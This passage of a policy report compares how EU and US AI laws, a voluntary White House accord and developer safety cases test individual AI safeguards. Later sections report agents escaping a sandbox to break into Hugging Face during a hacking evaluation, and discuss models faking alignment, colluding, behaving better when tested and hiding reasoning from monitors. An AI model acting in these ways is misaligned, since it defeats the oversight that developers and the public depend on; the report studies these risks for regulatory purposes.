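3. Each safeguard that falls leaves the others weaker and easier to attack.
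4. Therefore, opponents could dismantle a regime that works well as a whole.

Governments have made versions of this argument in court. Australia wanted the Appellate Body to judge its apple requirements as a set, and American pipeline regulators claimed the right to assess "mutually reinforcing" standards together. They had reason to worry about separate review even under more lenient tests. If a regime depends on all five of its safeguards, and each has an 80% chance of surviving a lawsuit, the chance that all five survive is only 33%.

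The objection is a good one, because if a government could defend any requirement by pointing to the success of the whole regime, courts could not strike down the pointless weekly report in the earlier pipe example. The Court of Justice found that Italy's ban on listed betting companies went too far only because it examined the ban separately from the useful police checks. But courts can reject such requirements without demanding that each safeguard be sufficient on its own. The weekly report fails the contribution test because it adds almost nothing to inspection and repair.

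This argument therefore counts against requiring each safeguard to be sufficient on its own, but not against reviewing each one separately. It also does not count against requiring each to meet a minimum level of performance, since showing that a fire door is too thin gives the owner a reason to replace it rather than remove it.

Challengers can also use the contribution test to dismantle a regime piece by piece. If a hotel has two sprinkler systems, each adds little given the other. A court that heard challenges to both on the same day and asked only how much each system adds might strike down both requirements. It should instead decide one challenge first, then judge the second system on the assumption that the first is gone.

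Operators can do the same under a total-system standard. Suppose a plant has six layers that each fail one time in ten, and its target is one failure in 1,000. If the layers fail independently, the operator can ask to remove three of them one at a time, truthfully saying each time that the rest still meet the target. Removing all three raises the risk a thousandfold, to exactly the target, so any shared cause of failure will push it over the limit. A regulator can prevent this by setting a minimum number of independent layers, regardless of the calculated risk.

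## What AI laws now demand of each safeguard

None of the main AI safety laws in Europe and the United States requires each safeguard to be sufficient on its own. The European Union's AI Act limits the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place, but the limit is vague. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, so each developer chooses the test for its own safeguards. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 contains no test that an outsider could apply.

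A duty to follow a published plan is different from a duty to reach a level of safety. Suppose one city requires hotels to publish a fire plan and follow it, while another requires them to keep smoke out of the stairs for thirty minutes. A hotel that publishes a plan to keep a full bucket of sand on each floor, and does so, would meet the first rule but fail the second.

### High-risk systems in the EU

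The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places detailed duties on providers of *high-risk* systems, who are normally the companies that develop the systems and sell them under their own names. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses people for credit, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as lifts and machinery.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires the provider to identify reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and adopt measures against them. The risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall.

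The article therefore limits the risk that remains from each hazard but sets no minimum for what each safeguard must achieve. Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects 100 of every 1,000 qualified applicants who have taken career breaks, and the provider considers 25 acceptable. Better training data would cut the number to 40. A recruiter who rereads the rejected applications would catch half of the wrongful rejections, leaving 50 without the better data and 20 with it, so the provider needs both measures to reach an acceptable number.

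The provider cannot use that success to excuse a different hazard, such as the software misreading foreign degrees. The fire-safety scores for American hospitals set a similar limit on trade-offs. The limit on overall risk covers cases where many hazards are each acceptable but together make the system too risky to use.

Providers must also give "due consideration" to how the Act's requirements for high-risk systems interact in their "combined application". The requirements cover data quality, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For example, if hiring software wrongly scores an applicant 12 out of 100, a recruiter who sees the score may skim the application and repeat the mistake, and the provider has to consider that risk. But Article 9 does not require the recruiter's check to be independent of the software. It also does not ban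 relying on a single safeguard, whereas the American rule for advanced reactors does.

Under "combined application", a provider cannot drop a requirement even if the rest of the system is very good. A company with highly accurate software must still arrange for human oversight. Each requirement is therefore a minimum, though usually a vague one. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

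Article 9 also requires the provider to apply the measures in order. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and then give users information and, where appropriate, training. A provider that reduced a risk to an acceptable level with a warning in the manual would still break this rule if it could have eliminated the risk through design. In this respect the article is stricter than a plain total-system standard.

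Paragraph 3, however, limits the risks "referred to in this Article" to those that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it exempts a grave hazard that nobody knows how to reduce from the test of acceptability. A regulator could argue that the *overall* residual risk must include such a hazard, but the limit in paragraph 3 seems to apply to that risk too.

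The article does not specify who judges what is acceptable. For most high-risk systems, the provider checks its own compliance before sale, and national authorities can disagree later. The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which it chooses itself but must set before it sees the results.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set them to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

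### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough that their failures or misuse could do serious damage across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but the article does not specify what level either duty requires. These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI.

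Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The Commission released it on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Signing is voluntary. It is the simplest way for a provider to show that it complies with Article 55, though the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way.

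A signatory must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and whether the overall risk is. Four risks are always on the list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

For each of these, the signatory defines measurable *tiers*, mainly by what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and explains why its method ensures the risks are acceptable. It may develop, sell or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

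The company must reach a level of safety, although it proposes that level itself. The Commission's AI Office receives the company's full framework and a report on each model. The report must justify the company's decision and list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification.

The decision must include a *safety margin* to allow for the model becoming more capable, tests that missed something, and safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". For example, a developer that measures its filters stopping 99% of dangerous requests might plan as if they stopped only 95%. It would then have to show that the risk would be acceptable even if five times as many requests got through.

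An AI developer that signs the Code could in principle rely on one very strong safeguard with a wide margin, which is roughly what the Nuclear Energy Institute wanted for reactors. This protects less than Part 53's ban on sole reliance, because a margin covers only mistakes that someone has anticipated.

The Code's test for acceptable risk applies to safeguards together, but the Code also sets some requirements for them individually. Safety mitigations must be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as attempts to trick the model or retrain it to remove its restraints. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for the purpose, which resembles the test European courts apply to trade restrictions.

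Under the Code, signatories are to allow for safeguards failing, so a second filter has a purpose even when the first is good. Reading the word "necessary" to mean that a second filter is not appropriate if the first one works would therefore be a poor interpretation.

The most useful rule about individual safeguards, found in an appendix on testing, requires a developer to test each safety mitigation in proportion to how much its decision depends on that mitigation. A developer that relies almost entirely on a single filter must test it much more rigorously than if the filter were one of five modest safeguards. Similarly, waterworks operators must prove the treatment credits they claim. The rule avoids having to set one minimum for every safeguard in an industry where safeguards change every few months.

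The Code does less to address shared causes of failure. The report to the AI Office must compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place to its risks at full capability, which shows the safeguards' combined effect. The Code lists defending against a model's ability to subvert its other safeguards only as an example of a possible mitigation, and nothing in the Code requires two safeguards that fail independently.

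The rules on cybersecurity come closer to a separate test for each safeguard. A signatory must protect its unreleased models from thieves and from its own staff. The attackers it must plan for include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. An appendix lists 25 objectives and a method for each. For example, the method listed for preventing unauthorised access to stored models is encryption. A signatory may only substitute a method that achieves the same objective. It cannot make up for a failure to control physical access with better encryption.

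Seven of the 25 objectives are the "prevention" of something, such as unauthorised physical access to the machines, and eight are the "reduction" of a risk. "Prevention" is best read as requiring a safeguard to prevent what the specified attackers could do, since the Code's goal is protection against them and no data centre could meet the requirement literally.

A developer does not have to follow the security rules for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption applies the contribution test, since securing the weaker model would protect nobody if a thief could download a better one.

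### Following one's own plan in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

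California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a *frontier AI framework*. The framework describes the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards it applies, cybersecurity, and the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company.

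One of the ten is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively itself. The developer only has to describe how it approaches this review, so the item does not require each mitigation to be adequate. The section does not define "adequacy" or specify whether it applies to each mitigation or to all of them together, and it does not forbid releasing a model whose mitigations fail the review.

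Once the developer publishes its framework, though, it must comply with it. Suppose it promises not to release a model if outside testers can extract instructions for a weapon within 40 hours. If the testers succeed after 30 hours and the developer releases the model anyway, it has broken the law. If it had promised only 20 hours, the same release would have been legal. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but cannot object that 20 hours is too few.

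A developer could therefore impose any of the tests in this report on itself. If it promised that each of its safeguards would work with the others switched off, standalone sufficiency would become its legal duty. It has a good reason not to make that promise, because it would face a penalty if one of its safeguards later weakened, while a rival with worse safeguards and a vaguer promise would not. It may also weaken its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

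Publication has some value because customers, journalists and outside experts can compare the frameworks and see which companies promise very little. Developers also must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed one filter was enough by itself, knowing it was not, would violate that rule even if its framework contained no test for filters.

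Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the law as foundational but limited, and questions whether regulation centred on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risk. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers follow their frameworks, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

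California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. That was a total-system standard, because it limited the risk from the model and left the choice of safeguards open.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, contained a similar ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk when the legislature passed it in 2025, but the legislature has since amended it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the amended Act and California's SB 53 as sharing one regulatory template, and SB 53 contains no such ban. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's summary, groups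 both Acts among laws that generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. In New York, too, the developer therefore writes the test for each safeguard. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois used the same template and added an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin on 1 January 2028.

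The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. As in American car emissions law, "contribute" applies to the source of the harm, not to the safeguard. A developer is responsible for a danger that its model only partly causes, but the Act does not specify how much of that danger any safeguard must remove.

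Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor in which it has no financial interest, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's main section, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

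The auditor mostly compares the company's conduct with its own framework. In the 40-hour example, an auditor would find that the developer released the model even though testers succeeded in 30. If the developer had promised only one hour, the auditor could report full compliance. The audit addresses the advocates' complaint that nobody checks, but not the objection that the developer chose the standard. Similarly, a financial auditor can approve the accurate accounts of a company that is about to go bankrupt.

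A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, with annual revenue just over $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue.

### California's outside verifiers

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. *SB 813* (2026), on GovBuddy's legislation-tracking site, notes that most California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they set another date, which would mean 1 January 2027.

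SB 813 creates a framework for *independent verification organisations*, outside bodies that assess AI models and systems. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes it as the first of its kind in the country. Before Newsom signed the bill, ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reported that the state would decide which organisations qualify to assess safety, risk and safeguards. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

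These laws regulate the people who check safeguards more than the safeguards themselves. CIO Dive says verifiers assess AI models and systems for compliance with state law. For catastrophic risks, the relevant state law is SB 53, which sets no minimum level of performance, so verifiers would have only the developer's own framework to judge performance by.

The two laws could still affect the test that developers use. If a few respected verifiers begin to examine whether safeguards share a cause of failure, developers that want their approval will have to consider this too. But verifiers could also compete for business by being easy to satisfy. Independence standards for auditors reduce that danger, though they don't remove it if developers can choose their own verifier.

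### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its wording. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

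1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack systems
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the reports

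The nearest thing to a test is the phrase "operating as intended", which describes what the team and the auditor must look for, but the company decides what is intended. The accord sets no limit on the remaining risk and no minimum for any control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

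The accord is also not legally enforceable. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's account from late October, reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing". The framework California requires must at least be public, and the state can penalise a developer that ignores it.

The accord's four layers are also better understood as one safeguard with three sets of inspectors than as a defence in depth. Only the internal controls act directly on the model. The team, the auditor and the committee all examine those controls, so they can catch neglect and broken equipment but not a mistake about what the controls should do. If nobody thought to have a company's monitors watch for attacks on its own systems as well as on outside ones, all three could truthfully report that the monitors were operating as intended.

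The signatories accepted that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring say that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Trump announced the body on 4 October 2026, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027.

Codifying the accord could change the legal position in Illinois, where a developer can comply by meeting a federal standard instead of the state's. The federal standard must require independent audits and the reporting of serious incidents at least as strictly as Illinois does. The accord could not qualify as it stands, because it imposes no requirements.

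### Who sets the level and who checks it

These regimes differ most in whether anyone outside the company can reject the level of safety it has chosen. EU authorities can overrule a provider's judgment that a risk is acceptable. An American state can generally act only if the developer breaks its own rules, misleads the public or fails to file a required document.

| Law or code | Safeguards | Test | Who judges |
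|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Measures against the risks of high-risk systems | Acceptable residual risk for each hazard and overall, with risks designed out as far as feasible | The provider, then national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code's safety rules | Filters, refusals, limits on access and similar measures | Appropriate individually, and together enough to make each systemic risk and the overall risk acceptable, with a margin | The provider, then the AI Office |
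| The Code's security rules | Protection of unreleased models | Each of 25 objectives, by the listed method or an equivalent | The provider, then the AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Those in the developer's framework | Whatever the framework promises | The developer, then the Attorney General |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Outside verification and auditing | Standards for the verifiers and auditors, not for safeguards | The state |
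| New York, RAISE Act | Those the developer describes | Whatever the developer commits to | The developer, then the state |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Those in the developer's framework | Substantial compliance with the framework and the Act's other duties | An outside auditor each year, and the Attorney General |
| White House accord | Internal controls, with three sets of inspectors | None beyond "operating as intended" | The company and the auditor it chooses |

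## How the tests apply to required AI safety measures

The AI laws now in force leave developers to write most of the tests themselves, so the differences between the tests are easier to see in an imaginary statute. Suppose a legislature requires the developer of any highly capable model to do four things:

1. test the model for dangerous abilities before release and publish a summary of the results
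2. maintain safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering what users send and receive
3. protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run the model, from theft
4. monitor the model in use, respond to incidents and report serious ones to a state agency

The stated aim is to reduce the risk that a model helps cause a catastrophe, and the agency writes the detailed rules. The legislature did not specify whether each measure must be adequate on its own.

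None of the four measures could pass the standalone sufficiency test, but all could pass the contribution test and, with some work by the agency, a minimum-performance test. Independence is the hardest to judge, and the evidence so far is discouraging.

### The four measures

Misuse safeguards and security protect against different people. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on his own machines without the developer's filters and monitors, so even perfect filters would not reduce that risk. Perfect security would not stop a customer who plans an attack through the ordinary service, because he never needs the weights. Like Johnston's fence and tamper-evident seals, neither can achieve the aim alone.

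Monitoring covers more routes to harm, but it helps only after something has gone wrong. If a monitor detects a theft of model weights an hour after it happens, the developer cannot get the weights back.

| Measure | Standalone sufficiency | Minimum performance | Independence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Fails, because a result stops nothing by itself | Testers must find a set share of planted weaknesses | Doubtful, because a missed danger leaves the other three too weak | Large if somebody acts on the results, otherwise none |
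| Misuse safeguards | Fails against thieves | Filters must stop a set share of hostile requests | Doubtful if several rely on the same training | Large for misuse by customers |
| Security of weights | Fails against customers | Must withstand a specified kind of attacker | Good if separate staff and systems run it | Keeps thieves from escaping the other safeguards |
| Monitoring and response | Fails when the harm is quick or irreversible | Must catch staged incidents within a set time | Depends on how readable the model's behaviour is | Large when the other safeguards have missed something |

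The agency could set the minimums without knowing the combined effect of the four measures. For example, it could stage 50 incidents a year and require the developer to catch at least 45 and respond to each within an hour. Its first figures would be somewhat arbitrary, as the old limits for Yucca Mountain were, and they would become outdated sooner than limits for rock and metal. A filter that stops 99% of the tricks known in January may stop a far smaller share of those known by June.

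### What a test result can do

Testing reduces harm only if people act effectively on the results. Suppose ten models a year are dangerous. Testers identify eight of them, developers act on the results for six, and the remedy works for five. Testing has halved the number of dangerous models in use. If the developers had ignored the results, equally accurate tests would not have reduced that number.

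Audits and incident reports prevent harm even less directly. An auditor who finds a broken monitor has to persuade somebody to repair it. An incident report helps people outside the company only if the agency warns other developers or orders a change, and the developers act on the warning or order.

If the other three measures did not exist, a developer who got a bad test result would have no filter to improve and no security to tighten, and could only hold the model back. The legislature could require that by banning the release of any model that fails. It would be reasonable to count the test and the ban as one measure, and that measure might come close to being sufficient for harms that occur after release.

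But models can do harm before release. In July 2026, agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that this happened during an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills. The test led to the harm, much as the extra aircraft engine in Downer's example can explode. The imaginary statute would not have covered the incident, because it requires monitoring only once a model is in use and protects only against theft of the weights. A legislature that requires dangerous tests should also require developers to contain them.

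### Safeguards that fail together

Three kinds of safeguard failed together in the Hugging Face incident. The agents' training did not keep them within their task, the sealed-off computing environment (the *sandbox*) did not contain them, and the monitoring did not lead anyone to stop them in time. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was strengthening its safeguards for monitoring, containment and *alignment* (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) at every stage of training.

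OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It also says that OpenAI now monitors frontier models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools. Perhaps the company monitored less closely earlier because it trusted the sandbox, which would be the kind of relaxation Johnston complained about.

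Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring, the system raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. If that is right, the monitoring can still work after containment has failed, as independence requires. But OpenAI had improved the system after the incident and then tested it on that same incident, and detecting a known incident is much easier than detecting a new one.

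Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, made the most systematic attempt to find out which AI safeguards share weaknesses. They took seven techniques for making models behave safely and seven conditions that might defeat them:

1. Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety.
2. Models become extremely capable, or their abilities jump suddenly.
3. Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
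4. AI systems collude with each other.
5. Training on some narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly.
6. Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
7. Models behave well in training but apply what they learned dangerously elsewhere.

The table gives the conditions in which each technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
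|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training steers the model towards those they prefer | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, perhaps 1 |
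| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside the model that correspond to ideas such as honesty | 3, 7 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a task among weaker AIs, and a stronger one learns from the result | 1, 7, perhaps 3 and 4 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, perhaps 2 and 4 |

(Dung and Mai's own table clears iterated amplification of conditions 3 and 4, but their discussion of it does not.)

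Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong supervision are the three least expensive measures to adopt. Every condition that may defeat human feedback may also defeat the other two, so on this analysis adding them to human feedback offers no dependable protection in those conditions. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since only condition 7 clearly threatens both, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general model.

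Dung and Mai base their argument on the research literature, not an experiment, and call it exploratory. Two techniques that are vulnerable to the same condition might still fail on different occasions, so the table does not give the shared fraction that an engineer would need for the calculation at the solvent tank. They also left out monitoring, testing and access controls, which make up most of the imaginary statute. Their results apply directly to misuse safeguards that depend on training a model to refuse, but hardly at all to security against thieves. They think the measures they left out are promising additional layers because they work so differently from the techniques they studied.

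Condition 1 does apply to the whole statute. One company pays for the testing, filters, security and monitoring, and it may cut all four if it is short of money or racing a competitor. A legal duty can do more about this common cause than about any other, because it imposes the same cost on the company's competitors.

Another common cause is the models' growing ability. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can catch a plan to cheat only if the model writes the plan down. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). More capable models can also be harder to test. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has worked with OpenAI on how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. If a model behaves better when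 it recognises a test, and hides its reasons when it knows somebody is reading them, the same ability weakens both the first and the fourth measures in the statute.

Safeguards can also weaken each other. If trainers reward a model according to what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write harmless reasoning while doing the same things as before, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would no longer work. To prevent this, OpenAI advises developers not to let automated graders see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is an independence rule, and the imaginary agency could adopt it without setting a required level of performance.

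### A safety case for all four

A total-system standard would limit the risk that remains after all four measures, and the developer would need a way to show that it had met the limit. The usual proposal is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport turned to safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made them doubt that following design rules was enough.

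*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Its example objective is that the chance of a model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths should be below one in ten million a year. The example's scope allows for a year of improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model goes beyond that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

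Under the imaginary statute, the developer would divide the risk by route into misuse by customers, theft, and harm the model causes by acting on its own. Suppose the developer expects one serious attempt at misuse a year. Its refusals and filters together fail one time in 100, its monitors fail one time in ten, and an attacker who gets past everything has one chance in 100 of killing 1,000 people. If these probabilities are independent, the risk from customers is 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times the limit. The developer must strengthen its safeguards or show that the model would give an attacker much less help.

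Most early AI safety cases would rely on the model's limited abilities. Buhl and colleagues sketch such an argument, in which the developer shows that a model stays below certain danger levels. For models that exceed those levels, the argument would have to depend on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to make that argument reliably. The risk figures would be mostly judgment, because testing cannot measure a risk as small as one in ten million.

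A safety case still has one major advantage over four separate rules. A developer who multiplies 0.01 by 0.1 in a safety case has claimed in writing that the filters and the monitors fail for unrelated reasons, and a reviewer can challenge that claim. Separate minimums don't require anyone to make it. Critics reply that safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and review. According to Buhl and colleagues, there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do.

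*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An argument that relies on the developer's own filters does not cover a stolen copy of the model, which can be run without them, so the safety case needs a separate claim about the security of the weights.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

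OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

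The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account of the guidelines, a member of another team must write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if new information, such as the discovery of a security flaw, undermines the case.

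The weakness of monitoring is that a person has to respond. The guidelines remedy this well by pausing the run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm within a set time. An inattentive employee then can't defeat both the monitor and the response. Records that nobody can alter also help investigators find out what failed.

The vetoes protect less than they seem to, because the people who hold them share an employer and face the same competitive pressure. A dissenting report from a colleague has the same weakness, though it is much better than nothing. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out, and not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

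The proposal can support a total-system standard only if the objective is specific enough to tell whether a run has missed it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its general policy on dangerous abilities, requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a highly capable model before deploying it. In November the company added that at each stage it checks whether its "combined protections are sufficient" for the model's abilities and access. Both phrases describe a limit on the system as a whole, but a company can meet them by revising its idea of what is sufficient. A regulator that adopted this approach would have to set its own limit, or at least require the developer to set one before seeing the results.

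### What would let an outsider check it

Someone outside the company needs access to the evidence, freedom to choose the questions, enough time, and permission to publish the findings, including what the company would not reveal. Current practice is far from this, as OpenAI's recent dealings with outside researchers show.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They had AI agents do much of the reading because there was so much material, and they acknowledged that the agents' judgment and reliability were significantly worse than a human researcher's. Reviewers who depend on AI to examine AI may miss some of the same problems as the AI they examine, especially if they use the same developer's models.

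OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims:

- training did not encourage models to subvert human control
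- demanding tests do not draw out subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the company would be able to detect the reasoning behind it

The last claim is the most important because the two before it depend on it. If a model can hide its reasoning, then seeing no attempts in tests or in use is weak evidence that there were none. Counting the claims in a safety case as separate support for the same conclusion would repeat the mistake of the solvent tank's owner, who multiplied failure rates even though the failures shared a cause.

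According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the agreements, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo's team can speak to and may withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

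An agency could use these disputes as a checklist. METR said in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Evaluators' right to explain what the company held back is perhaps even more valuable, because it lets readers give a safety case less weight the more of it nobody could check.

None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi complains. From 2028, Illinois will require auditors to check mainly this. The two jobs are complementary, since an assessor might find that a safety case is mistaken even though the company kept all its commitments, and an auditor might find that staff ignored a good safety case.

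An outsider also has to know when a developer needs a new safety case. InfoCom reported on 1 December 2026 that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed an agreed level of ability. They would base the level partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and the company's chief scientist acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare. A threshold that only the developer can measure would let the developer decide when the duty begins.

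### Weak rules for one firm in a chain

The imaginary statute puts every duty on the developer. Lobbyists might propose moving some duties to the companies that build products from the model, such as a firm whose software summarises doctors' notes, since those companies know their customers better. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) uses a mathematical model to show how such a rule could make the product less safe.

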